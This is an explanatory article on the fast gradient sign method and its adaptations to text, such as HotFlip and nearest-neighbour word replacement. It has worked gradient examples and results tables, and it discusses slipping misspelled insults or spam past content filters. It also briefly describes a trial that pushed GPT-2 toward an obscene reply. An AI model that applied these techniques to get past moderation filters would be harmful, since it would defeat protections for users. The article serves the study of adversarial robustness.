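# The fast gradient sign method applied to text: misspellings, content filters and large language models

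## What is the fast gradient sign method?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a technique for altering the input to a machine-learning model so that the model makes a mistake. It calculates how changing each number in the input would affect the model's error, then moves every number by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for images, where a small change to every pixel can be too faint to see. Researchers have since adapted it to text, which has no pixels and cannot be changed faintly. Their work is relevant to content filters, which are systems that score or block text, because a misspelled insult or spam message that anyone can read may still get past them.

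An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake, although a person would still judge it the same way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made an adversarial example from every image they tried, on every network they studied. Spam filters had the problem earlier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations against their simple linear classifiers to 2004. The 2013 method was slow because it solved a new optimisation problem for each image. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, which made it fast enough to produce adversarial examples in bulk, including for use in training.

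### How a classifier reaches a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). A linear classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. It does this once for each of the ten digits, which gives ten scores.

A neural network repeats the operation in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*). At the end, the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest number.

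The loss is a number that measures how wrong this output is for a given input and correct answer. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

The loss depends on both the model's weights and the input, so it has a gradient for each. During training, the input stays fixed, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. During an attack, the weights stay fixed, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the input changes. If the entry for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm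 for computing gradients in a network, computes both. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, describes training as finding weights that make the loss small and an attack as finding an input that makes the same loss large.

### Deriving the step

An attacker wants to change an input x, whose correct label is y, to raise the loss L of a model with weights θ as much as possible. The attacker may add a change r to x, but no coordinate of r may exceed epsilon (ε) in size.

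For a deep network nobody can answer this exactly with a formula, so the method replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation near x. Write g for the input gradient, with entries g₁ to gₙ. Then

L(θ, x + r, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

This is a first-order estimate: it treats the model as linear near the current input. The first term on the right is a constant, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, which means that each term can be dealt with by itself. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice for rᵢ is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε times the absolute value of gᵢ, and no permitted change can do better. (Chan reaches the same bound in one line with Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products.) Put together, the altered input is

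x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the entry is zero. That is the whole method.

Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient is (0.5, −2, 0.1) and ε is 0.1. The change is then (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.26. The third pixel contributes only 0.01, but it changes as much as the second because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow another to change more. If the limit were instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best step would be proportional to the gradient, with large changes to influential pixels and small changes to the rest.

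The altered values must remain valid pixels, so programs clip any that fall outside the permitted range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label, because the probability of the correct class may fall and still be the largest. The step is provably the most damaging one within the limit only for a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε at 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% on clean digits to 99%.

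### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear. Before 2014, the common guess was that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε × m × n. The effect on the output therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε.

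With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε of 0.01, the output shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0, although each input contributes only 0.001 on average. With ten inputs and the same ε and average weight size, the output would shift by 0.01.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 1,000 inputs goes up or down by 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1, the typical shift is about 0.03, about a thirtieth of the aligned shift. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast on MNIST, using changes found by their slower search. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the classifications were still right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

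Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the parts of a deep network behave almost like a weighted sum over short distances, even though the whole network is not one. They attributed this partly to engineers' preference for nearly linear components, which are easier to train. As evidence, they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit and found that the network's raw class scores changed almost linearly, with wrong answers over long unbroken ranges of ε. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%.

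The linear explanation has held up as an account of why a single step that takes little compute works so often. Whether it fully explains adversarial examples is still in dispute, and its proposers conceded that it did not cover every error they saw. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric alternative in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, this set had roughly 3,060 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in about 10 to 20. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space lies close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. The network classified 94.78% of clean images correctly, but none once an attacker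 could change each value by up to 8/255. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better. This evidence is a correlation, backed by a simplified mathematical model. The two explanations could both be right, because the geometric one concerns how near the wrong answers are and the linear one concerns how a single gradient finds them.

### What it did to image classifiers

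The original results date from 2014 and come from networks that are small by later standards. On MNIST with ε at 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with softmax on top) misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a type of neural network current at the time, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

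A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended its use by arguing that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits easily. Their change to a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, was invisible. In that demonstration, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, changed its label from panda to gibbon.

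In a later, larger test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A sixteenfold increase in the permitted change therefore had little effect on the error rate, and the model still classified about a third of the images correctly at the largest ε.

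FGSM as described so far is untargeted: any wrong label will do. In the targeted version the attacker picks a label t and moves the input so that the loss for t falls:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters when many classes are similar. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

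### Many small steps

A straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. After a large step the gradient may point somewhere else, and FGSM never checks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does check. It takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new point, takes another, and after each step returns the input to the allowed set. In the formula that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use,

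xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

α is the size of one step and Π stands for the return. When the limit is ε per coordinate, Π just clips each coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the allowed set.

In a small experiment in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) compared FGSM with 20 steps of PGD by attacking a compact network they had trained to 98.63% accuracy on MNIST.

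| Epsilon | Error rate under FGSM | Error rate under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% |
| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The extra steps help at intermediate values of ε, since neither attack achieves much at the smallest ε and both almost always succeed at the largest. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues got misclassification rates above 99% by iterating towards the least likely class.

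Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. This is why PGD became the usual test of a network's robustness, and why good results against FGSM alone are weak evidence of it.

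### Access and transfer

Both methods require white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights, because they need them to compute the input gradient. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as is normally the case with a commercial filter. NIST also recognises gray-box access, which falls between the two. The attacker might, for example, know the model's architecture but not its weights.

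A black-box attacker can still estimate a gradient if the system reveals its scores. Xu and colleagues describe a direct method, in which the attacker raises and lowers each input number slightly and compares the two outputs. For an MNIST digit, this takes 1,568 queries per gradient, two for each pixel. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

The other route is transfer, where an input built against one model also misleads another. An attacker sends inputs to the target system, records its labels, trains a substitute model on them, runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the results to the real target. The linear explanation suggests that this can work because models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights, so a direction that raises the loss in one will often raise it in another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when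 a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer, though. In the 2013 experiments, examples built against a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misled a similar network with layers of 200 units only 6.6% of the time, and examples built against the larger network misled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Between some linear models the rate was above 70%. The stronger attack does not always transfer better, either. Kurakin and colleagues observed that one-step examples transferred more readily than multi-step ones, which would favour FGSM for black-box use. Mądry and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. Examples from a separately trained copy left the network with 67.0% accuracy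 under FGSM and 64.2% under PGD.

### How text becomes numbers

A language model also computes with numbers, so text has to be converted into them first. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It might split "unreadable" into "un", "read" and "able". The model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and each token can be represented by a one-hot vector, which has a one at that token's position in the list and zeros everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the vector has 49,999 zeros. Some models work with characters instead of tokens, and then the position of the one indicates a character.

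The model has a table with one row of numbers per token. Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by this table selects that token's row, which is its embedding, the vector the model uses to represent it. The layers that follow process embeddings much as an image network processes pixels, and backpropagation computes a gradient with respect to them in the same way.

Gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values are continuous, according to NIST. A pixel value of 0.51 is as valid as 0.50. Text is discrete, so adding 0.01 to every entry of a one-hot vector produces a vector that doesn't represent any token, and a slightly shifted embedding usually won't match any row in the embedding table.

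## What happens when the method is applied to text?

FGSM can shift every embedding in a sentence in one step, but the shifted embeddings are hard to turn back into text. When FGSM is applied to an image, the altered numbers are the pixels of a new image file, which the attacker can send to anyone. A content filter accepts only characters and looks up the embeddings itself, so the attacker cannot submit the shifted embeddings to it.

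Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the fact that the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite. Their dictionary contained 10,000 common words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. An FGSM step would land on another word only if that word's embedding differed from the original by exactly ε in all 128 places, with the right sign in each, and in practice there is no such word. (Engineers do shift embeddings on purpose during training, as a form of noise, but then nobody has to turn them back into words.)

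Any change to a text is also visible to readers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* that images and audio tolerate small disturbances, whereas even a tiny change to a text turns one character or word into a different one, which may alter the meaning.

An attack on an image succeeds if the altered image fools the classifier and still looks like the original, because people will then give it the same label. An altered sentence can look almost the same as the original and deserve a different label. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds two requirements for text, that the altered sentence should read naturally and that its correct label should stay the same. Without the second requirement, the attack is trivial. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" can change the output of a sentiment classifier, which judges whether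 a review is positive or negative, but the classifier is right to change its answer because the review's meaning has changed.

### What counts as a small change

For images, ε limits the size of the step, and a small enough ε also ensures that people see the same picture. For text, researchers need another measure of closeness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the usual condition, G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where x is the original text, x̃ is the altered text and G is a distance the researcher chooses, so the meaning of ε depends entirely on G.

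The simplest way to measure how much a text has changed is to count edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Another measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that the two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Neither measure accounts for meaning. In "This film is now worth seeing", changing "now" to "not" takes one edit and reverses the advice, while misspelling "film" as "flim" takes two edits and leaves it unchanged. The Jaccard similarity is 5/7 in both cases.

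Distances between embeddings capture some meaning, but words with opposite meanings can also have embeddings that are close together, because they often appear in similar sentences. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, found that some embedding models place "better" next to "worst". Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, give "cheap" and "pricey" as another example.

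Researchers can also compare whole texts. Li and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a single vector, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the original and altered texts. They rejected any altered text that scored below 0.8. A higher score means a closer match, so ε is a minimum here instead of a maximum. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the field has moved from counting edits towards measures of meaning like this one. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attackers who want a text that looks the same from those who want one that means the same.

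The automatic measures can fail badly. Xu, Zhong and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether sentences were acceptable English, and it rated word salad as very acceptable. The choice of limit also greatly affects the results. Xu, Zhong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues in which the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points after the researchers tightened the constraints on meaning and grammar. A success rate for a text attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which changes the researchers allowed.

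### Does the change have to go unnoticed?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* requires that people not easily notice the change. Liang and colleagues also wanted changes that draw no attention, and added that the text must still serve its purpose. For example, a spam message that gets past the filter must still deliver its advertisement.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), describe the disagreement that followed over whether changes to a text need to go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that they do not, because someone who sneaks an insult past a filter only needs it to remain offensive. The counterargument is that some attackers have to deceive a reader as well as a filter. A phishing email must look plausible to its victim, and security courses teach people to look for errors. A fake review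 is useless if readers dismiss it as computer-generated.

Morris and colleagues proposed a weaker condition for such cases, non-suspicion, which requires that readers not suspect anyone has altered the text. They tested it on TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, by asking people which sentences a computer had altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

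A correctly spelled text can look more suspicious than a misspelled one. Tonni and colleagues cite a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which a reader might take for a typo. Another attack, TextFooler, changed the opening to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is hard to explain as a human mistake.

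Chen and colleagues seem to have the better argument for toxicity filters, because the sender of an insult wants the recipient to understand it and usually has little reason to hide the odd spelling.

### Shifting the characters directly

A 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, found that FGSM had inspired more follow-up work on language than any other attack designed for images. The most literal adaptation applies FGSM to the one-hot vectors of characters. Liang and colleagues tried this on a neural network that reads text character by character and sorts it into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film. The network correctly labelled a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle as Means of Transportation. FGSM changed the label to Company, but the text now contained the string "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle".

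Liang and colleagues called this unreadable, which is a little harsh, because most of the words are intact. The damage is mainly to the spaces, which have become letters. An FGSM step can lower the one in a one-hot vector to 1 − ε and raise the zeros to ε. If the program then picks the character with the largest entry, it keeps the original whenever ε is below 0.5. The network may have represented a space by zeros alone, which would make spaces much easier to change, because any entry that rose would then be the largest.

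Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the characters with the largest gradients. This changed less of the text, but it produced "purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea", which any reader would notice. After that, they used the gradient only to find the phrases that mattered most to the classifier, and chose the edits by other means.

### Matching the gradient's signs

Papernot and colleagues had already found a way to ensure that the method always produced real words. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a 2019 survey, describes their work as the first known study of adversarial examples in text. The team trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and then attacked it.

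The algorithm selects a word in the review and calculates how the model's score for the review's current label would change with each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding. Like FGSM, it keeps only the signs, which show whether to raise or lower each number to reduce the score. It then subtracts the word's embedding from that of each word in the dictionary and chooses the replacement for which the signs of the differences best match these directions. If the label has not changed after the replacement, the algorithm moves on to another word in the review.

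Suppose embeddings had only four numbers and the desired directions were (+, −, +, +). A candidate that differs from the original word by (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1) matches three of these signs. One that differs by (5, −4, 6, 3) matches all four, so the algorithm ranks it higher, even though it is much further from the original word. The method keeps the signs from FGSM but drops ε, so closeness to the original word does not affect which replacement is chosen.

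The algorithm changed the model's answer on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words per review out of an average of 71.06. The number of replacements is more informative than the 100% success rate, because the algorithm keeps replacing words until it succeeds. Papernot and colleagues reported attack results only for these training reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly before the attack. On reviews it had not seen, its accuracy was only 78.21%.

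Nobody checked whether the altered reviews kept their meaning. In the published example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Most people would still take this as a negative review, but they might be less sure after nine such replacements. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work. According to the 2019 survey, grammatical errors were very likely because the algorithm chose at random which words to replace.

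### Moving to the nearest word

In 2018 Gong and colleagues proposed an adaptation closer to the original FGSM. It shifts every embedding in the text by ε in the direction of the gradient's signs, then uses nearest-neighbour search to replace each shifted embedding with the real word whose embedding is closest.

The search for the nearest word either keeps the original word or replaces it with another, as a two-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the words' embeddings are (0, 0) and (1, 0), the text contains the word at (0, 0), and the gradient's signs are (+, +). FGSM moves the embedding to (ε, ε). Its squared distance is then 2ε² to the original word and (1 − ε)² + ε² to the other word, so the other word is closer only if ε is greater than 0.5. The search therefore returns the original word at ε = 0.4, leaving the text unchanged, and the other word at ε = 0.6.

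The replacement word may also raise the loss far less than the shift that led to it. FGSM raised both coordinates, but the new word differs from the old one only in the first. If the gradient is (0.1, 2) and ε is 0.6, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.06 + 1.2 = 1.26 for the shifted embedding but only 0.1 for the real word.

The replacement can even lower the classifier's loss. If the other word were at (1, −0.4) and ε were 1, the shifted embedding would be at (1, 1), which is slightly closer to that word (1.40) than to the original (1.41). The search would choose that word, and the estimated change in the loss would be 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

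Real embeddings often have hundreds of coordinates, which tends to raise the necessary ε. For example, a candidate word might differ from the original by the same amount, c, in every coordinate, upwards in some and downwards in others. If all these differences match the gradient's signs, the search ranks the candidate above the original once ε exceeds c/2. If only 55% match, ε has to exceed 5c. If half or fewer match, no ε is large enough. With 300 coordinates, few words will match the gradient's signs much better than chance.

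The blogger suzyahyah ran into this in an informal trial with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, described in *Adversarial NLP examples with Fast Gradient Sign Method*. The goal was to find an input close to "hey how are you doing? I'm doing fine." that would make the model reply with a particular obscenity, so the trial used the targeted version of FGSM, which subtracts the gradient's signs. It used ε values of 0.7 and 0.8, which suzyahyah explained had to be high to move the embeddings far enough to reach other words. These values can't be compared with the 0.5 in the example above, because the scale of ε depends on the embedding table and suzyahyah measured closeness by angle instead of straight-line distance. The trial also showed that the method can't add or remove tokens, because it replaces them one for one.

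### How often it succeeds

Li and colleagues tested their own attack, TextBugger, against two baselines: FGSM with nearest-neighbour search, and changing 10% of the words at random. They used three older types of model and two collections of film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes (an average of 32 words per text) and IMDB (about 216).

| Model | Reviews | Success rate of FGSM with nearest-neighbour search | Share of words it changed | Success rate of random changes |
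|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Rotten Tomatoes | 32.4% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 41.1% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Convolutional network | Rotten Tomatoes | 25.7% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 36.2% | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 25.0% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 31.5% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

The gradient helps, since random changes almost never worked. FGSM shifts every embedding, yet at most 10.6% of the words changed, presumably because most of the shifted embeddings were still closest to their original words. But the success rates count only changes of label. Replacing "worst" with "better" would count as a success if it changed the label, even though it would also change the review's meaning. Li and colleagues did not assess how well the baselines preserved the text, citing their low success rates, so the share of true adversarial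 examples may be lower than the table suggests. TextBugger itself, which misspells or replaces selected words, succeeded between 80.2% and 95.2% of the time.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) lists success rates of 25.7% and 36.2% for FGSM with nearest-neighbour search on a convolutional network. These rates and those for the other baselines are identical to the figures from Li and colleagues, so they should not count as independent confirmation. The paper also reports that the FGSM attack was slower than TextBugger, taking 0.7 seconds per text compared with 0.05.

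*Elephant in the Room* reports much worse results from a separate test. Xu, Zhong and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that was 96.8% accurate on short Yelp reviews. They took five steps instead of one and tuned ε to bring the classifier's accuracy down to roughly 90%, 80% and 70%. They then compared the altered reviews that fooled the classifier with the originals using BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases on which identical texts get 100. The BLEU score was 34.6 when accuracy was down to 93.0%. It was 2.7 when accuracy was down to 72.7%, which means almost none of the original wording was left. HotFlip, an attack that replaces individual words, reduced accuracy to 75.3% with a BLEU score of 80.0.

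Steps proportional to the gradient itself did about as badly, with a BLEU score of 4.6 at 77.8% accuracy, so using only the gradient's signs did not cause the poor results. Xu, Zhong and colleagues concluded that mapping shifted embeddings directly back to words is unworkable for language.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues. Both teams used Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the same pre-trained embeddings. Li and colleagues report success rates of 25% or more with fewer than 8% of the words changed. In the other test, the attack reduced accuracy only from 78.8% to 66.3%, by which point the BLEU score had fallen to 4.9. The extra steps and different values of ε may explain some of the gap.

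In their 2021 paper, Xu, Zhong and colleagues blame the word salad on the method's treating all tokens as equally vulnerable. Every position gets the same ε, so a value large enough to replace the one word that matters will probably replace many that don't. As a remedy, they describe replacing words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, and stopping as soon as the classifier's output changes.

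### Decoding a shifted vector

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, trained an encoder, which turns a whole text into a vector, together with a decoder, which writes a text from a vector. The attack encodes a news story, applies one FGSM step to the vector with ε at 0.05, and decodes the result. The decoder can write a new text for any vector, so the attack does not need a nearest-neighbour search to match the shifted vector to an entry in a table.

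Sooksatra and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics with 90% accuracy. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the right topic for the text decoded from the original vector and a different topic for the text decoded from the shifted one. The success rate depended heavily on the topics: 27.7% for turning sports stories into world news, 18.24% for turning science and technology into business, and 0% for turning sports into business.

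Much of the output is fairly fluent, but the decoder changes the story even before the attack alters the vector. It turned a report on American cyclists winning Olympic medals in Athens into one about a cricket match between Australia and India, and a report on Burundi calling for sanctions against rebels into one about Israeli troops killing two Palestinians in Gaza. The broad topic stayed the same each time, which was enough for the experiment. But a spammer who used this method would lose the original message, even if the text got past the filter.

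## How does a gradient pick which letters to change?

A model that reads text character by character has an input number for every possible character at each position, including the characters that aren't there. The input gradient has an entry for each of these numbers, so it estimates how the loss would change if, say, the "d" in "mood" became a "p". The attack in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses one gradient to compare every possible one-letter substitution in a text, then makes the one with the largest estimated rise in the loss.

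### The same estimate with different permitted changes

FGSM and HotFlip both try to maximise the same first-order estimate, g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ, where g is the gradient and r is the change to the input. They differ in which changes they permit. In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues solved for images, every coordinate of r can be anything between −ε and +ε, so the best change moves all of them. In HotFlip, r has to turn one letter into another. If the present character is a and the new one is b, the one-hot entry for a falls from 1 to 0, the entry for b rises from 0 to 1, and no other number in the text changes. All but two terms of the sum disappear, which leaves

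estimated change in loss = g(b) − g(a)

where g(a) and g(b) are the gradient's entries for the two characters at that position.

Suppose the alphabet has only the letters d, p and t, and the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 0.2 for d, 0.9 for p and −0.4 for t. Changing d to p should raise the loss by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and changing d to t should lower it by 0.6, so HotFlip would choose p.

FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient's entries because it can change every coordinate at once. HotFlip can make only one substitution at a time, and picking the best one also requires the sizes of the entries.

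An attacker can rank all the substitutions with one forward pass through the model (to compute the output) and one backward pass (to compute the gradient). A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character substitutions. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the model 13,800 times to find the best one.

The same rule works for words and avoids a weakness of nearest-neighbour search. A one-hot vector selects a row of the embedding table, so g(b) − g(a) equals the dot product of the embedding gradient and the difference between the two words' embeddings. HotFlip therefore scores the actual replacement word, whereas nearest-neighbour search scores a shifted embedding and then looks for a word near it. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, that search chose a word that HotFlip would rank below making no change, because its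 estimated effect was −0.7.

### A worked example: "film" to "flim"

Liang and colleagues published the gradient entries for a real misspelling, so readers can compare the gradient's estimate with the actual effect. Their character-level network classified a description of the comedy *Maisie* as Film with 99.6% confidence. After they changed one "film" to "flim", it classified the text as Company with 99.0% confidence.

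The misspelling replaces "i" with "l" at the second letter and "l" with "i" at the third, so it changes four input numbers. The estimate adds the gradient for each number that rises from 0 to 1 and subtracts the gradient for each number that falls from 1 to 0.

| Change in the input | Gradient of the Film loss | Contribution | Gradient of the Company loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter, "i" falls to 0 | −0.01913 | +0.01913 | 4.61543 | −4.61543 |
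| Second letter, "l" rises to 1 | 0.00707 | +0.00707 | −1.71717 | −1.71717 |
| Third letter, "i" rises to 1 | 0.01457 | +0.01457 | −3.50519 | −3.50519 |
| Third letter, "l" falls to 0 | −0.03177 | +0.03177 | 7.62243 | −7.62243 |
| Total | | +0.07 | | −17.5 |

All four changes raise the loss for the true class and lower it for the target class, as intended. But the totals are very poor estimates of how much the losses changed. The Film loss started at about 0.004, which is −ln(0.996). Once Company had 99.0% of the probability, Film had at most 1%, so its loss was at least 4.6. The estimated rise of 0.07 was therefore at least 60 times too small.

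For Company, the estimate was too large. A cross-entropy loss can't go below zero, and the Company loss probably started at about 5.5, so it could not have fallen by 17.5. (The starting value is an inference from the table. In every row the Company gradient is about 240 times the size of the Film gradient, which is roughly what softmax produces when Film has 99.6% and Company has nearly all the rest.)

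Both errors arise because the loss is curved. While the network gives the correct class a high probability, the Film loss is almost flat, and it climbs steeply only when the probability starts to shift to another class. The Company loss is steep at first and levels off as it approaches zero. A straight line drawn at the starting point misses both bends. FGSM can limit this problem by taking a small step, such as the 0.007 per number in the panda photograph. Letters don't allow such small steps, because each substitution changes two input numbers by 1. An estimate of −17.5 is therefore good evidence that the Company loss will fall, but not of how far it will fall.

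Liang and colleagues took "flim" from a collection of common misspellings rather than finding it with the gradient. They then used the gradient to show that this misspelling was a change in the right direction.

### How good is the ranking?

HotFlip can work with inaccurate estimates of how much each substitution raises the loss, as long as they rank the substitutions in roughly the right order. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimates on a model that translated German into English. They used the estimates to choose one letter to change in every word, then compared the predicted rise in each sentence's loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. They judged this good enough for ranking. The estimate may be better for a single letter,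 because the test changed every word at once and linear estimates tend to be less accurate for larger changes.

The change ranked highest by the gradient is not guaranteed to be the best one. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) therefore used a variant called HotFlip+, which uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then runs the model on the candidates. Its results appear below, after the search method it modifies.

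### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of substitutions. To turn "cat" into "chat", the second letter changes from "a" to "h", the third from "t" to "a", and the empty fourth place becomes "t". The estimate for the insertion is the sum of the estimates for these three substitutions. A deletion works the same way, with the letters moving left. The shifting stops at the end of the word because the model stores each word separately, with blank places after it.

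A sum can be larger simply because it has more terms, which would favour insertions near the start of long words. HotFlip therefore divides each estimate by the length of the change. One substitution changes two numbers by 1 each, so its length is √2, and N substitutions have a length of √(2N). HotFlip divides the estimate for the insertion in "chat" by √6, or about 2.4, compared with 1.4 for a single substitution. This correction may not matter much. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tried two ways of normalising the estimates in 2018, when they added a fourth operation that swaps two neighbouring letters, and found that neither had much effect.

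### Searching for several changes

One changed letter is often not enough. The simplest way to choose more is a greedy search, which makes the best change, computes a new gradient for the altered text, and repeats. It needs a new gradient because each change can alter the effect of the others. But a greedy search never undoes a change, so it can miss the best pair of changes if that pair doesn't include the best single change.

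Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. HotFlip kept ten. It extended each with the most promising changes, scored each result by adding up the estimates for all its changes, and kept the best ten for the next step. In the 2018 work, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by adding the estimate for the next change to the true loss of the text so far, which stops errors in earlier estimates from accumulating.

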